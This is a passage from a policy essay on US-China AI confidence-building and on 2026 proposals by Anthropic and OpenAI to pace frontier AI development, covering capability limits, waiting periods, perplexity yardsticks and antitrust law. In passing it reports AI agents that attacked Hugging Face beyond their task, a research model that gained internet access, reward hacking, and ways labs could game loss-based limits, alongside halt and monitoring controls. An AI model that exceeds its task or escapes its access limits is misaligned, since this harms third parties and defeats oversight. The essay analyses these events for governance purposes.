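Governments need the companies' knowledge. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies and universities have much of the knowledge about frontier risks but governments have the authority to manage a crisis. For example, Anthropic traced accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers, which is work that ministries usually can't do. Investigators would need the same skills to discover whose AI agents had broken into a foreign network. Companies' expertise can also benefit other countries. The open Chinese model that Hugging Face used against OpenAI's agents came from Z.ai, according to Xiao.

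The opposing view is that a company that profits from a rival's exclusion cannot build that rival's confidence. For example, two months after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking ability, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). Chinese officials ought to want to know this if it is true, but Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has lobbied to limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy.

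An invented example shows how much this conflict of interest weakens a warning. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain model is dangerous. A neutral laboratory would warn about 90% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, so a warning from it should raise the official's estimate to about 82%. The official believes that an American competitor would also warn about 90% of dangerous models, but about 45% of safe ones, because it gains from the suspicion. A warning from the competitor should therefore raise the estimate to only about 33%. The competitor's tests may be just as good, but the official cannot know that unless someone else repeats them.

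A company from either side, whether OpenAI or Alibaba, is poorly placed to judge the other side's models, decide whether a rival has kept an agreement, or hold both countries' secrets. A rival government also has little reason to trust a company's assurance that its own unreleased model is harmless, because the government cannot test the model and the company has a product to protect.

Incidents are more suitable, because the other side often has its own evidence. If OpenAI told a Chinese hospital which addresses its agents had used and when they had stopped, the hospital could check the answer against its own records and would soon discover if it was false. OpenAI could be useful in such a case even if it were unpopular in Beijing, as long as the US government backed the message. Xiao would similarly start with emergency contacts at government agencies, while building better links between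 officials and technical experts.

Tests written by a foreign company require even less trust. A Chinese laboratory can read an American company's questions about nerve agents, discard the bad ones and run the rest on its own computers, so it matters little whether the company favours chip controls. Planning a crisis exercise or agreeing on what counts as loss of control also requires little trust.

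Chinese experts may still object if the Americans write everything. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from May 2026, includes the views of Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University. She wants the two countries to exchange incident reports, evaluation methods, red-teaming experience and ways of tracing content. Her proposals resemble much of the list that OpenAI and Berkeley published in 2023. But she thinks China would not accept a framework for assessing risk that the United States had defined by itself. An American company that wants Chinese developers to use its tests would do better to offer them as a draft and run some Chinese tests on its own models in return.

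## Have companies proposed real limits on their own development?

Seven of the 23 people who wrote the 2023 list of confidence-building measures worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, and none of the measures on it would slow any developer down. In 2026 the heads of both companies asked for governments to have the power to block dangerous models and for the whole industry to slow down. These proposals are the best evidence against the charge that AI companies will offer only easy disclosures. But they vary greatly in what they require, and most of the restraint in them depends on someone else acting first.

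### June: a power to block releases

Anthropic had long argued for transparency laws such as California's SB 53. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the worst risks would take, so early rules might have targeted the wrong ones. Disclosure, he argued, would produce the evidence for better laws. By June 2026 he thought the risks had arrived and it was time for binding regulation. This is the progression from small measures to limits that Shoker and colleagues had hoped for, although Amodei has an interest in presenting his company's record that way.

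He modeled his proposal on aviation regulation. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release. Anthropic's accompanying framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

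The blocking power covered deployment, so a company could presumably have kept training a blocked model and testing it internally. The following month, agents that OpenAI was still testing attacked Hugging Face, and a power to block releases would not have stopped them.

The proposal did not bind Anthropic until a legislature acted, though the company promised substantial money to support it. The US government used a cruder method in June, when its export restrictions took two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide for 18 days. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) uses the episode to argue for something in between. According to one official, the administration had first asked Anthropic to hold the models back, without success. Amodei wanted any blocking power to rest on outside tests and include protection against arbitrary decisions, so he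 could consistently object to this use of it. Still, a foreign official would notice that Anthropic had called for a power to block models but apparently declined to hold back its own when asked.

In June, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. He also wanted the United States to expand and tighten its export controls. Other countries could join the coalition once they met its standards. The Decoder called this "Cold War logic". The plan aimed to outcompete China, and it asked nothing of China and offered it no restraint.

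### September: three steps, one of them binding

The Hugging Face attack made it more acceptable to discuss slowing AI development. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and he later said companies might have to pace development while society adapted. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

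Amodei published his plan on 12 September, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI had begun to help build its own successors (recursive self-improvement) and that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same disregard for its task could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

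His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take long enough to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of that time. He compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought an extra year or two would be much more useful now. This offers another explanation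 for why the 2023 list has no limits, though it comes from someone whose company was growing quickly in the meantime.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, a transparency measure under which an evaluator can report that a company is moving too fast but can't slow it down. The steps that would limit development needed the agreement of competitors, Washington and Beijing. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei the same day. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips, had already disagreed. According to Parekh, both governments declined.

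OpenAI also asked Congress that month for mandatory safety rules based on what models can do, and promised to support state laws until Congress acted (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Two weeks later Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. His proposal was more inclusive than Amodei's June coalition, because China could have helped write the standards from the start. But calling for standards does not commit OpenAI to any particular limit.

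In an earlier post, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for coordinated action that could include slowing frontier development. But in the same post they named building an automated AI researcher, which would speed up the process that worried Amodei, as one of OpenAI's three core goals. The Decoder found this awkward.

### November: Anthropic's waiting period

On 30 November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. For the last element, he suggested blocking the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest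 AI model over safety concerns*). The power to block training could cover dangerous models that no customer ever uses, which the June proposal could not easily do.

He also wanted federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas and did not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and strongly agrees with both passages. A company seeking weak federal rules to replace stricter state ones would have asked for the opposite.

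This time Anthropic also took two steps that slowed its own work. It delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, which moved the start from November to January (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Amodei said the company would use the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and the wait could grow over time (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

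A fixed two-week wait matters more as development speeds up. Suppose a company needs 100 days to build each generation of models, using the previous generation for much of the work. If the wait simply adds 14 days, the company produces about 12% fewer generations a year. If AI cuts the work to 20 days, the same wait means about 41% fewer. The company cannot produce more than 26 generations a year, however fast the models become. Staff could probably do useful work during the wait, which would make the effect smaller.

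### What does Anthropic ask of China?

Amodei consistently supports both cooperation with China and restrictions on it. In his November summary of the September plan, the United States would seek coordination on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He applauded the incident channel between the two governments and also backed three bills, which Mowshowitz lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

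Amodei's position on a complete pause is less settled. In the November essay he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. A week later he supported a pause, provided it was global, verifiable and included China, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. He doubted that such an agreement would last. *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists the measures he preferred, including national regulation, chip export controls and limits on distillation. The export controls and distillation limits would mainly slow Chinese developers.

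This combination has a precedent. Throughout the talks at Helsinki and Stockholm, the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc, and the Soviet Union still signed. But those controls did not determine how many troops it could field. Chips largely determine how fast a country can develop AI, so the United States would be asking China to accept a limit on AI while continuing to restrict the supplies China needs to reach that limit.

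Another difficulty is that a ceiling on capability stops the leader first. If American labs reached it in March and Chinese labs were six months behind, the Chinese labs could keep improving until September and catch up. Beijing might like such a limit for that reason. Amodei has promised that pacing need not sacrifice America's lead, which makes his plan acceptable in Washington but unattractive in Beijing. To keep that promise, he needs something besides the ceiling to stop Chinese developers from catching up, and export controls are the obvious choice.

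### OpenAI's limits and the perplexity yardstick

On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. To pass each threshold, a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards, and the first threshold should depend on whether people could still monitor what the models did. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make this commitment.

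They suggested a way to measure progress but, as Constantin points out, did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

The measure is perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be only part of a word). If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, then over *N* words

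log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*<sub>i</sub>

Suppose a model gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its log-perplexity is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, so on average it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower score. When researchers measure log-perplexity on the raw model that pretraining produces, they also call it the pretraining loss.

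Pachocki had proposed the measure a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. The labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to meet a set milestone. He also published OpenAI's own scores. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, he acknowledged that the scores gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. Publishing them therefore meant giving up some competitive advantage, unlike many of the disclosures on the 2023 list.

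In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a paper for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A limit set 0.05 below the current level would take labs more than two years to reach at the old rate and less than four months at the new one. A limit of this kind takes effect sooner when progress speeds up, unlike a fixed date.

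Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own curve and offered to collaborate. He thought loss was an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it.

His first objection is that a limit on pretraining loss misses much of what makes models capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Pretraining loss does not reflect what the model learns at that stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit that held GPT-4o's successor to the same loss would still have allowed o3.

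Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. The score depends on the text a developer uses for the test, and OpenAI used code from its own systems. If several companies shared a test, they would have to keep its text secret, because a model trained on it would predict it unusually well. A company that wanted to stay under a limit could leave similar text out of pretraining, then teach the model that material later.

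The third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, such as reward hacking. According to Lorica, Kaplan also warned that labs could use a halt in pretraining to find better training methods.

These objections to using loss as the only limit are convincing, but Pachocki had suggested combining it with other measurements, so the companies disagree less than it first appears. Limiting computing power, an obvious alternative, has a similar weakness. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A government cap at that figure, which is also the threshold in SB 53, would not have prevented Anthropic from releasing those models.

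The table separates what each company took on from what it wanted others to do.

| Proposal | What the company does now | What waits for rivals or governments | What China would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Funds a campaign for the law | Mandatory tests; a power to block releases | Nothing specific, but face tighter chip controls |
| Anthropic, September | Admits embedded evaluators | Common limits on the rate of progress | Coordinate on safety and accept verification |
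| OpenAI, September | Supports state safety laws until Congress acts | US safety law; international standards | Adopt the shared standards |
| Anthropic, November | Waits 14 days after each new frontier model; delays one training run | A law that can block training | Coordinate on safety while chip controls continue |
| OpenAI, November | Publishes its loss scores | Capability limits, as yet without numbers | Presumably, have its labs accept the same limits |

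### Promises withdrawn and training paused

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy went further than a 14-day wait. It committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities advanced faster than its safety measures. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026.

Amodei's June essay makes a general case for changing such policies. He wrote that a fixed list of safety requirements can lead a company to spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that turn out to matter very little, while missing bigger risks. Voluntary frameworks are easier to correct than laws. That is a good argument for letting a company revise its methods, but a foreign government cares whether a promise will still hold next year. If Beijing had relied on Anthropic's pledge to pause, it would have lost that assurance in February without any say.

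The November delay does not restore Anthropic's 2023 pledge. The pledge said in advance what would make the company stop, so rivals could base plans on it. They cannot do that with a single delay that Anthropic chose in 2026 for its own reasons. The delay also applied to pretraining, and a company can keep improving its existing models through reinforcement learning while it waits. Kaplan described the same loophole in OpenAI's proposal.

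The timing is another reason for suspicion. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion, and Amodei announced the delay 11 days later. Cynics will say that he waited until the company had its money, though he also risked annoying the people who had just bought the shares.

OpenAI has paused some of its development after incidents. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. This second pause was in effect when Altman addressed the Security Council on 23 September. OpenAI described its new precautions in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of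 an order to halt.

Altman and Brockman later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and used it to argue for shared rules that would keep cautious labs from falling behind. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that executives had been telling the public that they could not safely slow the race alone. Yet OpenAI stopped for 11 days by itself and remained a leading developer, though this does not show that a lab could do the same for a year.

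### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

The second of Amodei's three steps might violate American antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially strict about agreements to fix prices or restrict output. Suppose two labs each release a major model every four months and agree to do so every eight months instead. Their subscribers would keep paying the same monthly fee for older models, and neither lab would have to worry about losing them to the other. A court could treat this agreement as a cartel, whatever the labs' reason for making it.

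Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to compete on price because, it argued, cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court held that the society could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. The law can also apply to agreements about the pace of innovation. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls. Joint safety standards and research usually carry much less legal risk than an agreement to delay products.

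Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman answered that safety work does not need to wait for one. Both can be right, because companies can test each other's models or share information about vulnerabilities without agreeing on how fast to advance. A shared limit on progress is most likely to need antitrust protection.

Within a week, on 18 September, chatbot subscribers filed the first lawsuit, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). It helps their case that three rivals endorsed Amodei's essay so quickly. But since a 2007 Supreme Court decision, plaintiffs have had to allege facts that plausibly suggest an actual agreement,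 and similar behaviour alone is not enough. The companies can point out that Amodei presented coordination as something still to be arranged, with government support.

Most of the antitrust experts whose answers the US Chamber of Commerce published in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and offer a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. One risk of an exemption is that executives who may lawfully discuss when to release models could also discuss prices.

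The government can issue guidance on what it will not prosecute, but, as the September suit shows, that guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses. A cautious company lawyer might therefore still advise against any common limit.

Pachocki's design partly avoids the problem, because each lab would adopt the limits individually. A company may lawfully decide on its own to slow down, even if it hopes others will follow. But the more openly it makes its restraint conditional on theirs, the more the arrangement resembles an agreement.

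The antitrust problem is most serious for voluntary limits between companies and much less serious for legislation, such as the laws that Amodei proposed in June and November. Companies may lobby together for a law, even one that reduces competition, and obeying it is not in itself a conspiracy. The problem would also largely disappear if two governments agreed on a limit and each imposed it on its own developers. A private pact between OpenAI and Alibaba would still be exposed to American antitrust law, which can apply to foreign agreements that affect the American market.

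### Are the leaders asking others to stop them?

Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but he wants governments to set the rules on pace, rather than the firms that profit from those rules. When Amodei published his September essay, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares amid talk of a $30 trillion market. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would suit the one in front.

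Amodei has since moved closer to that view, at least on paper, because his November plan depends mainly on legislation. He has also answered the charge that a safety-minded company should not be racing at all, arguing that a company can pull others towards better practices and does so more effectively when it is ahead. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field, and says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not, and considers even its best practices woefully inadequate for superintelligence.

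The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the commitments to pause that Anthropic had withdrawn in February. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 within a week.

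Axios reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Landymore made the same point about Altman sarcastically, remarking that it was a pity nobody was in a position to do something about AI's speed.

The leaders argue that one company's restraint would achieve little if its competitors carried on. Altman and Brockman want shared rules for this reason, and Amodei adds that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first. The argument has some force, because if Anthropic stopped for a year, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese labs would probably continue, and the most cautious company would have less influence over what they built. But it justifies refusing only limits that would be useless or ruinous for one company to adopt alone. A company could still promise, for example, to pause when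 a named test gives a named result, provided that its main rivals have publicly promised the same. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published such a conditional offer with actual numbers.

The proposals are therefore better evidence of what the leaders would accept than of what they will do. Under the theory of costly signals, a company reveals little by calling for a law that may never pass. Anthropic's delay and waiting period and OpenAI's pauses reveal more because the companies gave up time, though only weeks so far.

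### Would any of this constrain states?

The 14-day wait meets Puscas's test for a constraining measure, as would a law that blocked training above a threshold. Embedded evaluators, risk assessments and published loss scores do not meet it.

A confidence-building measure between states also needs a state to make the promise, and no state has yet promised any of these limits. The United States has not offered China a waiting period or a ceiling on capability. Anthropic could lengthen, shorten or abandon its waiting period without asking anyone, and Chinese officials would have no standing to complain.

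The blocking powers that Amodei proposed are domestic, but they would allow the US government to offer a confidence-building measure to another state. With a law of the kind he outlined in November, Washington could promise a rival that no American company would train a model beyond an agreed threshold without agreed safeguards, and could then make its companies comply.

Altman and Brockman's limits are the most ambitious candidate and the least finished. They resemble the Stockholm rules but don't specify any numbers. To set those numbers, the two countries would need a common measure of capability. Loss scores would be awkward to use because the countries' evaluators would have to agree on a secret test text in a fair mixture of languages, run it on raw models that developers guard closely, and find some way to count the gains from reinforcement learning.

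A waiting period would be easier to write into an agreement because it doesn't require measuring intelligence. Each government could require its developers to report when they finish training a new frontier model and to wait an agreed number of days before using it to build the next. This would combine notice with restraint, as the 1986 rules for large military exercises did. The two sides would still have to define a new frontier model, and inspectors would need access to the company's internal records to check whether it had used the model early. A Chinese developer would also have to wait while American export controls continued to limit its access to chips, so Beijing would probably ask for something in return that Amodei has so far ruled out.
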